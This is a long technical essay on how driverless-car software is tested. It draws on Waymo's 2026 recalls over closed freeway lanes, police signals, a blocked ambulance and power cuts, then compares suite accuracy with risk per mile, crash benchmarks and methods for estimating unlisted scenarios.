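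Drivers may not enter a ramp or lane closed by signs or cones. Waymo's recall filings and press accounts of them list 24 incidents in 2026 in which its cars entered one.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 | One incident in Phoenix, past a ramp-closure sign into a planned construction zone |
| April 19 | Five more of these in Phoenix |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
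| June 25 | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving with updated software |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more incidents |
| November 9 | Three more incidents |

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April incidents until it had improved how its cars detect and respond to closures, then restricted it again after May 18. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on June 17 for 3,871 cars, the company says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both.

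A text item can't test whether software recognises a construction zone, because the writer has to mention the cones or the signs. Crews tend to space cones more than a car length apart, so software that looks only for free space will find some between them.

The other explanation is that two goals conflicted, as in the school-bus recall. A test item that covers only whether a car may enter a coned-off lane involves no conflict, and almost any system would get it right. A better item adds a truck braking hard in the open lane, which makes the closed lane look like an escape route. The car should brake and stay in its lane if it has room. This explanation would fit the account of Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, who said, "The Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge" (The Washington Times, 2026). But a passenger can't tell which hazard the software was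 responding to.

The June update addressed both explanations, according to the amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* of July 2. It made the cars better at recognizing construction zones and gave those zones higher priority relative to other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detects that it may already be in one, which limits the harm if the other two changes fail. All affected cars had the update by June 29.

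Eleven incidents followed in the 40 days from October 1. None of the listed incidents happened from July to September, which may mean that the fix worked until a later change undid it. Waymo may also have listed only the incidents that led to its second recall, or its cars may have encountered fewer closures in the summer.

They do show that the incidents came in clusters, with 15 of the 24 happening on three days. Since the cars share their software, if one mishandles a closure, the next is likely to do the same. If the seven cars of May 18 entered the same closure, Waymo could have prevented up to six of the incidents by rerouting the rest of the fleet after the first. A scenario with a single car can test for the original mistake but not for this kind of rerouting.

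In November, one of the cars also tried to get past a police roadblock. California Highway Patrol officers were running a "traffic break", in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake before the police blocked the shoulder too (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

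Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, takes this as a sign that driving is social behaviour as much as rule-following. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, but slowed down anyway on seeing a police car swerving with its lights on. Hogan's experience is a good argument for testing whether a system can handle an unfamiliar practice. But California's driver handbook describes traffic breaks and tells drivers not to pass the patrol car, so a scenario writer who read the whole handbook would have found the rule.

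California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department cited the traffic break and three cars that had entered construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions. Waymo stopped freeway rides across the country the following week. On November 19 it filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 cars. As of November 30 it had no software fix and was instead keeping its cars away from the hazard, as with the floods.

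### Staying stopped for a police officer

A police officer's directions override traffic lights and signs. In 2019, Waymo released a video of one of its cars following an officer's signals at an intersection where the lights were out (Datta, 2019, *Waymo Self – Driving Cars Are Now Capable Of Reacting To Police Hand Signals*). *Waymo’s robotaxis pass the first responder test* (Hawkins, 2024) reports that an independent evaluation later found that Waymo's cars could detect emergency vehicles and respond to hand signals from traffic police.

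Waymo filed another recall on the same day in November 2026 as the freeway recall, because its cars sometimes failed to stay stopped for an officer. According to a summary of NHTSA's notice by the Chinese news outlet 界面, *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a car would stop at the officer's signal but might then enter the intersection without permission. The recall covers cars with software older than the September 17 update.

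The recall came after a collision. The car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

The favourable 2024 evaluation is consistent with the recall. The software changed between the two, and the faulty version would also pass a test that ends once the car has stopped.

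The fault may be one of memory. If the software treats an officer's signal as something it has to keep seeing, the order lapses when a truck drives between them. A truck 12 metres long, moving at 18 km/h, blocks the view for about 2.4 seconds. A system that decides once a second would make two or three decisions in that time with no officer in sight, and if the traffic light was green it might go. The rule it should follow is

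always (held → (stationary until waved on))

where *held* means that an officer has signalled the car to stop. Losing sight of the officer doesn't count as being waved on.

A scenario writer could write, "An officer has signalled you to stop. A truck now blocks your view of the officer, and the light is green." But because the text includes the order, a system that doesn't retain orders could still answer correctly. To test memory, the tester has to present the events one at a time and never repeat the officer's signal. A simulator does this naturally, and the tester can vary how long the truck blocks the view.

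The scenario writer also needs to decide what the car should do if the officer doesn't come back. Officers leave when they finish directing traffic, and a car that kept waiting for a wave would block the junction. It is probably best for the car to ask a remote agent after some delay, but the tester would have to choose how long.

Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall. If the September 17 release contained the fix, some cars ran the faulty version for up to seven more weeks.

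Police also use tape to close off areas. In February 2026, Atlanta's police department warned its officers that a Waymo car "may not be able to recognize crime scene tape", according to Hoodline's *Atlanta cops get six page playbook for reining in waymo robotaxis* (2026). On November 20, a Waymo car drove through police tape at a crash investigation in Phoenix, according to Focal News' *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (2026). If the cars have trouble seeing the tape, a photograph of thin tape at night would be a much better test than a written scenario.

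Waymo's statement that it had received no school-bus citations since March is not evidence that its cars drove well in Atlanta. The city's court system could not process traffic citations for a car without a human operator, so the Atlanta order required officers to write a report instead.

### An ambulance with no way through

In the usual emergency-vehicle scenario, an ambulance comes up behind a moving car that has room to pull over. The situation was different in Austin on March 1, 2026, after a gunman killed three people and injured 15 others at a bar in the city's nightlife district. A Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene, and the ambulance driver had to look for another route, according to The Texas Tribune.

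Less than two minutes after reaching the car, a police officer got in and drove it into a nearby parking garage. Emergency officials said the delay did not significantly affect patient care or the overall response. In its statement, Waymo thanked the first responders but didn't explain why the car had stopped there.

A standard written item would not have caught this failure, because it checks whether the car stops for the ambulance, and here the stopped car was the problem. A human driver would have reversed, turned into the garage or made room some other way. The test should measure how long the ambulance has to wait before it can pass. This requires a simulated street with a closed end, a crowd and perhaps an officer waving the car backwards.

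An earlier collision in San Francisco would have been easier to write as a test scenario. In August 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi entered an intersection on a green light and collided with a fire truck on an emergency call. A writer can take this scenario straight from the emergency-vehicle rules, although a text version would leave out the buildings that can hide a fire truck at a city corner until very late.

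Since the end of May 2026, Texas has required companies to get state authorisation before carrying passengers without a driver. A company must certify in writing that its vehicles can comply with traffic law and give the state a plan for how emergency responders should deal with them. These rules would have helped in Austin mainly by ensuring that the officer knew how to move the car, but Austin's police already knew how. The rules set no limit on how long a car may block an ambulance. They also rely on the company's own word about traffic law, and Waymo could have signed such a certificate in good faith in 2025, when its cars were illegally passing school buses.

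### When every car asks for help at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* includes a photograph of a Waymo car that had stopped during the power cut. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that the company had to take its cars off the road because they could not drive without working signals.

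In California, drivers must treat a dark signal as an all-way stop. Waymo says its cars wait at dark signals for a remote agent, so the main problem was probably not that they lacked this rule. Waiting for an agent works well when one light is broken, but it can fail during a power cut even if every car and agent does the job correctly.

A simple queue shows why, using invented numbers. Suppose there are *N* cars, each drives for *Z* seconds between one dark signal and the next, and *m* agents each take *S* seconds to answer a question. Once all the agents are busy, the average wait at each signal is

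wait = *N* × *S* / *m* − *Z*

If 20 agents each need 30 seconds per question and each car meets a dark signal every two minutes, the formula gives a wait of 30 seconds for 100 cars, which is just the time the agent needs. With 500 cars, the wait is 630 seconds, or more than ten minutes at every junction. The real result would be worse, because the waiting cars would block each other and everyone else.

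A car tested alone at a dark traffic signal would pause for 30 seconds, cross correctly and pass the test. The failure depends on the number of cars and agents, so a tester has to simulate the whole fleet. The developer can then decide whether to hire more agents, let cars cross without asking an agent, or withdraw part of the fleet when the signals go out.

Having a second agent confirm every answer might prevent errors like the one at the Austin school bus, but it would double the agents' work. With 500 cars and the same 20 agents, the wait would rise to 23 minutes. A developer could limit the second check to questions where a wrong answer would endanger someone, such as those about school buses.

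### What the manuals got right

In six of these failures, a manual or traffic code already had a rule for the hazard: deep water, closed lanes, traffic breaks, an officer's signals, ambulances and dark traffic signals. This is decent evidence that a scenario writer who starts from the manual will find hazards worth testing.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because a manual that covers nearly every common hazard will have an entry for nearly any failure, without showing which entries will cause trouble. DriveReg draws on 562 rules for three cities, or about 187 per city. If a writer picked 30 of 187 rules at random, each rule would have a 16% chance of being picked, and the suite would cover about one of these six. Experienced writers should do better than chance, but a suite of 30 would still probably miss some.

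An item that covers the right rule must also include the details that expose the fault. Of the items discussed here, only the flood item could do this with little more than the manual's wording, and even that needs a speed limit and an option to stop. The freeway item needs a second hazard, the police item an interruption, and the power-cut item several hundred cars. Manuals leave these details out because human drivers rarely need them. People remember that an officer told them to wait, and they don't ask a control room for permission to cross.

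These cases also came to light because something went wrong. Bystanders are more likely to film a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance than one that pulls over, and Austin's log of 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023 has no matching list of encounters that went well. Waymo's cars may yield to ambulances correctly thousands of times a month, but as with the school buses, the number of encounters is missing. If the 11 freeway incidents of October and November came from 50 encounters with closed lanes, the cars failed more than one time in five. If they came from 50,000, the cars failed about once in 4,500.

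## From suite accuracy to risk per mile

The number of encounters also determines how much a failed test item matters. A suite score counts all failures equally, although a car will repeat a mistake in a common situation every day and may go years without meeting a very rare one.

### One factor out of three

To estimate a car's risk, engineers multiply three quantities for each situation and add up the results:

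risk per mile = Σ (exposure × probability of failure × harm)

Exposure is how often the car meets the situation per mile, and harm is the average injury or damage when the car gets it wrong. In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) multiply the same three factors, with the probability of a crash as the middle one, and sum the products over every scenario in the operational design domain.

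The accuracy of a suite with *n* items is a simpler average:

suite accuracy = (1/*n*) × number of items passed

Suite accuracy measures how often the system succeeds, but it leaves out exposure and harm. Leaving out exposure can by itself put two systems in the wrong order. Suppose each system below always fails in the situations it failed in the suite, and never fails anywhere else.

| | System A | System B |
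|---|---|---|
| Items failed, out of 30 | 1 | 3 |
| Suite accuracy | 97% | 90% |
| How often a car meets each failed situation | Once per 1,000 miles | Once per million miles |
| Failures per million miles | 1,000 | 3 |

System A has the better score but fails 333 times as often on the road.

Accounting for harm can reverse the ranking again. Suppose A's failure is to wait at a red light where the law allows a left turn, which delays the passengers by half a minute, while B's failures include driving into deep floodwater. B is then the more dangerous system, because one drive into floodwater easily does 333 times as much harm as a short wait.

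Breaking a traffic rule usually hurts nobody, so the rate of violations is not enough to estimate harm. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) separates the rate of a scenario from the probabilities of hazardous behaviour, of a collision and of an injury. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets a stopped school bus once per 1,000 miles, passes it illegally once in 500 encounters, hits a child in one of every 2,000 illegal passes, and injures the child in nine of every ten collisions. Multiplying these gives about one injured child per 1.1 billion miles. A written school-bus item helps to estimate only how often the car passes illegally.

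Testers can also use the formula in reverse to set a pass mark. The method in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) needs an exposure estimate for each scenario and a tolerable rate for each level of severity. Suppose the limit for serious injuries is one per 100 million miles, and a car meets the scenario once per 10,000 miles. Then at most one encounter in 10,000 may end in a serious injury, and showing this by testing alone would take almost 30,000 passes in a row. Because the limit applies to each scenario separately, 500 scenarios exactly at the limit would together allow five serious injuries per million miles.

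### Where exposure and harm figures come from

The simplest way to estimate exposure is to count how often a scenario occurs in recorded driving. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) defines exposure as the expected number of encounters with a scenario per hour of driving. The method tags the recordings with activities such as braking or changing lane, then searches for the combination of tags that makes up the scenario.

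This works well for common events such as lane changes but poorly for rare ones. If three million miles of recordings contain three encounters, the best estimate is one per million miles, but the 95% interval runs from one per 4.8 million miles to one per 340,000. Estimating the rate to within about 20% takes about 96 encounters, or 96 million miles of recordings at that rate. If the recordings contain no encounters, the rule of three gives only an upper limit on the rate.

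Waymo had this problem when it was preparing to offer driverless rides in San Francisco. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) report in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that urgent conflicts were too rare in the company's driving data to study directly, so they counted situations that might lead to one. Groups of more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times more likely in San Francisco than in suburban Chandler, Arizona. Scooters and skateboards passing close and fast were 17 times more frequent in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Such counts can sensibly guide which scenarios to add, but they don't measure how often these situations lead to a conflict, such as a pedestrian stepping out of the crowd.

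Police databases hold many severe crashes but little about the seconds before them, and they miss unreported crashes. Naturalistic driving studies, which record ordinary people's driving with cameras and sensors, also capture near misses. Kusano and colleagues used both kinds of data.

To assess harm, they used models that estimate the probability of serious injury from the details of an impact. A simulated crash counted as serious if this probability reached 5% for a collision between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Researchers build such models from investigated crashes. Nobody has a comparable model for when an empty taxi blocks an ambulance, because the harm depends mostly on the patient.

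Exposure figures from human drivers may not fit a robotaxi either. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) argues that exposure depends on the driving system. For instance, a car that keeps a long gap faces fewer emergencies when the car in front brakes. A developer can also lower exposure on purpose, as Waymo did by keeping its cars away from roads likely to flood.

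### Counting crashes over miles

A fleet's crash record needs no list of situations. Each situation occurs as often as it occurs, and each failure does whatever harm it does, so ordinary driving supplies the weights. The price is distance, especially for deaths. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The arithmetic is the same as for a perfect score on 30 scenarios:

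miles needed = −ln(0.05) / human fatality rate = 3.0 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American traffic fatality rate since 2014 at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 214 to 272 million miles without a death. Measuring a fatality rate near the human one to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or almost nine billion miles at the lower rate.

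By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. But their calculation applies only if the fleet has had no deaths and its software performs the same throughout. Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category, because it considers its mileage too low for a significant result.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study, found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million or so driverless miles, through 2024. Human drivers in the same areas would average 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance and would have a 33% chance of none, so Waymo's record was weak evidence that its fatal crash rate is lower than theirs.

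Injuries are common enough to compare. The table shows Waymo's latest figures, in crashed vehicles per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The first row corresponds to about 182 injury crashes, compared with 1,023 expected from the benchmark. The gap is too large to be due to chance, so any serious objection has to be about the benchmark or what the comparison leaves out.

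### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and mileage for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing crashes by the miles driven by all vehicles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

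Waymo then raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The airbag benchmark has no such correction and still shows an 82% reduction.

The weighting by area can matter more. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times its figure for Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues, who used the whole urbanised region without weighting, found nearly equal human rates in the two places, at 1.27 and 1.33. Replacing Waymo's San Francisco benchmark with theirs, corrected for unreported crashes, would lower the reduction there from 90% to 64%. The weighting is reasonable because dense streets have more crashes and Waymo's cars spend much of their time on them. Even so, the city percentages are less certain than they appear from their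 narrow error bars.

The IIHS study is also the best outside check on Waymo's result. Teoh and colleagues read the crash narratives that companies must file with NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Because this judgement is subjective, at least two of the three authors had to agree. They counted 64 such crashes for driverless Waymo cars, a rate 68% below the human one, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. For injury crashes, the rate was 81% lower. They still relied on Waymo for the mileage. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

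Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare robotaxis with how people actually drive, but they distinguish this from a comparison with how well a person could drive. Nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively, which an attentive-driver benchmark would require. If attentive, sober drivers had half the average injury-crash rate, Waymo's rate would be 64% lower than theirs.

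Waymo's advantage over human drivers in injury claims is only slightly smaller when the comparison is limited to newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent models with modern driver assistance.

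A stronger objection is that driverless cars are often empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 28% of driverless-car crashes caused an injury, compared with 44% when the driverless car was occupied and 66% for human-driven cars. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of the difference in severity, but not for any difference in the number of crashes. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and the airbag figures show the same 82% reduction. This is a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain most of the result.

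The comparison's omissions matter more for rare situations. Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car. Police data work the same way, so this is fair to both sides, but it leaves out cases where a robotaxi makes a cyclist swerve into a parked van or passes a school bus without hitting anyone. The comparison also excludes freeway driving, so the closed-lane incidents of 2026 could not have affected it.

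Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other companies or new places. A new place also provides too little data at first to show much. In Austin, they found that Waymo's crash rate was about 3% higher than the human rate, but this figure was based on two crashes. By June 2026, after 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

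### Did scenario tests predict this record?

Waymo has published two kinds of scenario test that can be compared with its later crashes. In one kind, the collision-avoidance tests, Kusano and colleagues simulated more than 13,000 situations in which another road user does something surprising, such as jumping from the back of a delivery truck into the car's path. Many of the simulations used sensor data from encounters staged on a test track.

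Waymo ran the same situations with a model of a sober driver whose eyes are always on the danger. No real driver is always this attentive. To pass, Waymo's software had to do at least as well as the model on both collisions and serious injuries. It had to do so within each of 35 groups of scenarios, and also overall for vehicles and for unprotected road users. The software passed before driverless service began in San Francisco and central Phoenix.

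Kusano and colleagues did not weight the scenarios by how often they occur, and said they were not trying to predict a crash rate. They also avoided collecting large numbers of scenarios that the model driver would pass easily or in which it could not avoid a crash. A pass is therefore evidence only that the cars should cope well with other people's mistakes.

In the second test, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler between 2008 and 2017 (*Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*). They then reran each crash in simulation with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers, covering 91 driver roles in all.

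| Role of the replaced driver | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made the first unexpected move | 52 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Had to respond to it | 39 | 82% | 10% | 8% |

The perfect result in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because many fatal crashes begin with somebody speeding, driving drunk or running a red light, and software that obeys the law never creates those conflicts. The responding role is a harder test. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared the software with the attentive-driver model in the 16 cases where the software still had to make an urgent manoeuvre. The software prevented 12 crashes and the model 10. If the 12 included all of the model's 10, the paired test gives a p-value of 0.5, so the count alone doesn't show that the software was better.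 The software also cut the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model.

The 82% in the table matches the later 82% reduction in injury crashes only by coincidence. The first is a share of 39 simulated roles in fatal crashes, and the second is a drop in injury crashes per mile.

A better comparison is by type of crash. In every "unchanged" simulation, another vehicle struck the Waymo car from behind, which the car in front can do little to prevent. If the simulations were a good guide, the fleet should have improved least on rear-end crashes. Waymo's record through June 2026 fits this prediction well.

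| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but a sixth of those in the human benchmark. The Waymo car is usually the one struck. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of rear-ending another vehicle was 91% lower than the human rate, while its rate of being struck from behind was 40% lower. Jang, who included other operators, found that driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle in about 12 severe crashes for every 100 in which they were struck from behind.

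The simulations got the pattern right, but it was easy to predict because reports from the first years of testing in California had already shown that self-driving cars were mostly hit from behind. A more convincing check would be to put several versions of the software with different test scores on the road and see whether the lower-scoring ones crashed more. Versions that fail presumably never carry passengers, so that evidence is unlikely to appear. One company's success is also weak evidence that a similar pass would mean the same for another company's cars.

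There is no road record to compare with scores on hand-written decision suites. The UCLA system has never controlled a car in traffic, and no fleet operator appears to have published its score on that suite or on DriveReg.

Waymo's tests also could not have revealed the school-bus or flood failures, because all 13,000 scenarios concern urgent reactions to another road user's surprising move. Those failures involved a stopped bus, which does nothing surprising, and floodwater, which isn't a road user.

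### A good average with one bad situation

Waymo's crash record is compatible with its school-bus violations, because failures in a rare situation can barely change an overall crash rate, just as they can barely change an average test score. In the first half of 2026, the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles a month. If the bus fault had injured one child every month, the injury-crash rate would have risen by about 0.06 per million miles, and the reduction in injury crashes would have fallen from 82% to about 80%.

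The Austin violations could have been ten times as frequent without changing the injury figures, as long as no child was in the way.

Waymo argues that its cars must be able to handle many of the challenging situations that people handle, because otherwise its crash rates would be higher. This is convincing for situations that are common or often end in a crash, but low crash rates don't show that the cars can handle any particular rare situation.

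A regulator can guard against this by limiting the risk from each situation as well as the total. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests similarly require the software to pass in every group of scenarios, so good results with trucks can't make up for poor results with pedestrians. But Waymo groups the scenarios by type of conflict and road user, so a fault in handling school buses would show up only if they had their own group.

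### Miles driven by earlier software

Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover every software version since its driverless service began. The company pools them because smaller samples give less certain results, and it notes that recent miles make up most of the total. More than a third date from the first half of 2026.

Even so, a pooled record is slow to show a change in safety. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes over the last 10 million miles, the pooled rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles, and the reported reduction in injury crashes would still be 82%.

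The older miles do support the more modest conclusion that the company has probably learned how to avoid releasing software that crashes a lot. Teoh and colleagues point out that studies of successive generations of the technology, using different methods, found crash rates 64%, 55% and 68% below human rates, so the company has kept its advantage through years of updates. But the same release process let through the school-bus fault of August 2025, which caused violations but not crashes.

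Waymo could detect a doubling of injury crashes fairly soon by counting the new release's crashes separately. Over 10 million miles, which the fleet now covers in about three weeks, it would see about 13 injury crashes instead of seven. An increase in serious-injury crashes would be harder to detect. Even a tenfold increase would mean only about one such crash over that distance, and there is a 10% chance of seeing at least one without any increase.

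Miles driven on older software remain useful for estimating exposure. How often a car meets a stopped school bus depends mainly on the city, the route and the time of day, so a count from last year's software is still roughly right after an update, even though the update can suddenly change the probability of failure.

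## Finding the scenarios that nobody listed

The risk formula adds up only the situations on its list, so a situation that nobody listed counts as zero, however often it happens. A hand-written test suite likewise omits any situation its writers didn't think of. In the summer of 2025, a writer could have turned every section of the Texas traffic code into test items and still missed the case of a car that waits for a school bus and then classifies itself as blocking the bus.

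### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard, covers hazards that arise when no part of the car has broken, such as when software misjudges a flood. It sorts situations by whether they make the car behave dangerously and whether the developers know about them.

| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A stopped school bus that the car reliably waits for | Floodwater on a fast road, once Waymo had identified the defect |
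| **Unknown** | A pedestrian with a disco ball, if the car simply yields | A car that seems to block the bus it is waiting for, until Waymo found the fault |

Testing moves situations from the bottom row (unknown) to the top row (known), and engineering moves them from the right column (hazardous) to the left (not hazardous). The standard's aim is to shrink both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. A written suite can check only the top row, because people can only write down situations they know about. Software updates can also add unknown situations, as Waymo's did in August 2025.

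### Estimating the unlisted share

Statisticians can estimate how much is missing from a list without knowing what is missing. The Good-Turing estimate, which *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) applies to counting distinct items in a stream of data, needs only two counts:

unseen share ≈ situations seen exactly once / all observations

Suppose a fleet has logged 200 encounters with situations that call for a special rule.

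| Situation | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Stopped school bus | 90 |
| Ambulance with siren | 60 |
| Closed lane | 40 |
| Officer directing traffic | 6 |
| Dark traffic signal | 2 |
| Flooded road | 1 |
| Police traffic break | 1 |

Two situations appear only once, so the estimate is 2/200, or 1%. About one in every 100 further encounters should be of a kind that is not in the table. The reasoning is based on comparing each encounter in the log with the other 199. Only the flood and the traffic break have no match, so two of the 200 encounters are of a kind not found among the rest. The next encounter should be new about as often.

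*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls this share the "missing" probability mass. If each car meets a special-rule situation every 100 miles and 1% of those situations are unlisted, a fleet that drives 16 million miles a month would encounter unlisted situations 1,600 times a month. But the 1% estimate is rough, because its standard error is also about one percentage point.

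*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method from situations never seen to those with too few examples for a system to be reliable. In the table, kinds of situation seen exactly once should make up about another 1% of future encounters (twice the number of kinds seen twice, divided by 200). Together with the kinds never seen, they would account for about 2% of encounters.

The method assumes that the observations are random draws from the traffic the car will meet, so it doesn't work on a hand-written suite. In a suite of thirty different items, each appears once, which would give an unseen share of 100%. The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the encounters. Splitting the 90 school-bus encounters by road layout, direction and weather would create some groups with a single member, and the estimate would rise even though the log hadn't changed. The method also doesn't measure how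 dangerous the missing situations are.

### Measuring coverage

A related approach estimates how many recordings a developer needs before a list is probably complete. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) treat this as the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets someone must buy to get every card in a set. They used a neural network to sort 9,841 three-second drone recordings of German motorway traffic into groups of similar scenes. They then added an imaginary group with no recordings in it, gave it a fixed frequency, and simulated random draws until every group had turned up.

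The table shows how many recordings they needed for 95% confidence.

| Frequency of the imaginary group | 64 known groups | 128 known groups | 253 known groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

The bottom row is close to the 300,000 that the rule of three gives. The number of known groups matters far more in the top row, probably because the rarest known group also has to turn up. With 64 groups, the 9,841 recordings would be more than enough to call the list complete down to situations of one in 1,000, but with 128 groups the same recordings are only a third of what is needed. Roßberg and colleagues have no reliable way to determine the right number of groups. They also balanced the data to make left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane about equally common,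 so the frequencies are not those of a real motorway.

de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, propose four measures of how well a set of scenarios covers a car's operating conditions or a body of recorded driving.

| Measure | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Tags | How close each pairing of a scenario category and a tag, such as "cut-in" and "truck", comes to having *n* examples |
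| Time | Share of recorded moments that belong to at least one listed scenario |
| Actors | Share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in a listed scenario |
| Actors over time | Share of the time that nearby vehicles spend in such a part |

Tag coverage was 100% for *n* = 10 on the same motorway recordings, with ten categories, 18 tags and more than 200,000 scenarios. Time coverage was about 75%, but adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", raised it to 100%.

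That jump shows how easy the time measure is to satisfy. De Gelder and colleagues warn that two categories, driving on a motorway and driving on any other road, would also cover every moment. Similarly, the category "driving along a street" would count as covering a car that illegally passes a school bus. Roßberg and colleagues point out a different weakness in the tag measure, which cannot detect a situation that has no tag. If nobody created a tag for police traffic breaks, a database containing no traffic breaks could still score 100%.

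Low scores are more useful than high ones because they show a developer which combinations to record next. The value of a 100% score depends on how good the list of categories and tags was.

### Generating scenarios from traffic rules

A program can extend a suite by writing new scenarios. *TARGET* (Deng, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to turn a traffic rule into a form with four parts: the environment, the road, the road users and the behaviour expected of the car. For a rule about T-intersections, the form might have the car at the end of one street, another vehicle on the through street, and "yield" as the expected behaviour.

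The model then compares the form with the rule and corrects any inconsistencies. It also replaces its own wording with terms from a fixed list, such as "go forward" instead of "go straight". Another program finds a suitable place on the simulator's map and writes the script. During the run, a monitor logs positions and speeds and uses them to detect violations.

A later summary of the work, *TARGET* (2025), reports 284 scenarios from 54 rules. The scenarios produced 610 violations, collisions and timeouts in tests on seven driving systems, and developers confirmed two of these as genuine issues. One fault can cause many violations, so 610 is not a count of separate faults.

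Deng and colleagues traced more informative causes in an earlier round of tests. One system failed to detect stationary objects, another misjudged its own position, and a third drove so cautiously that it stalled. A written item would have missed all three because none of them involves ignorance of the law. Generating scenarios from a list of rules can therefore uncover faults that nobody listed.

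### Rebuilding crashes

Crash reports contain situations that no test writer had to imagine. In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026) sampled 100 of the 2,538 cases in a federal database of crash injuries. In one case, a driver fell asleep on a two-lane road, drifted across the centre line and hit an oncoming Volkswagen.

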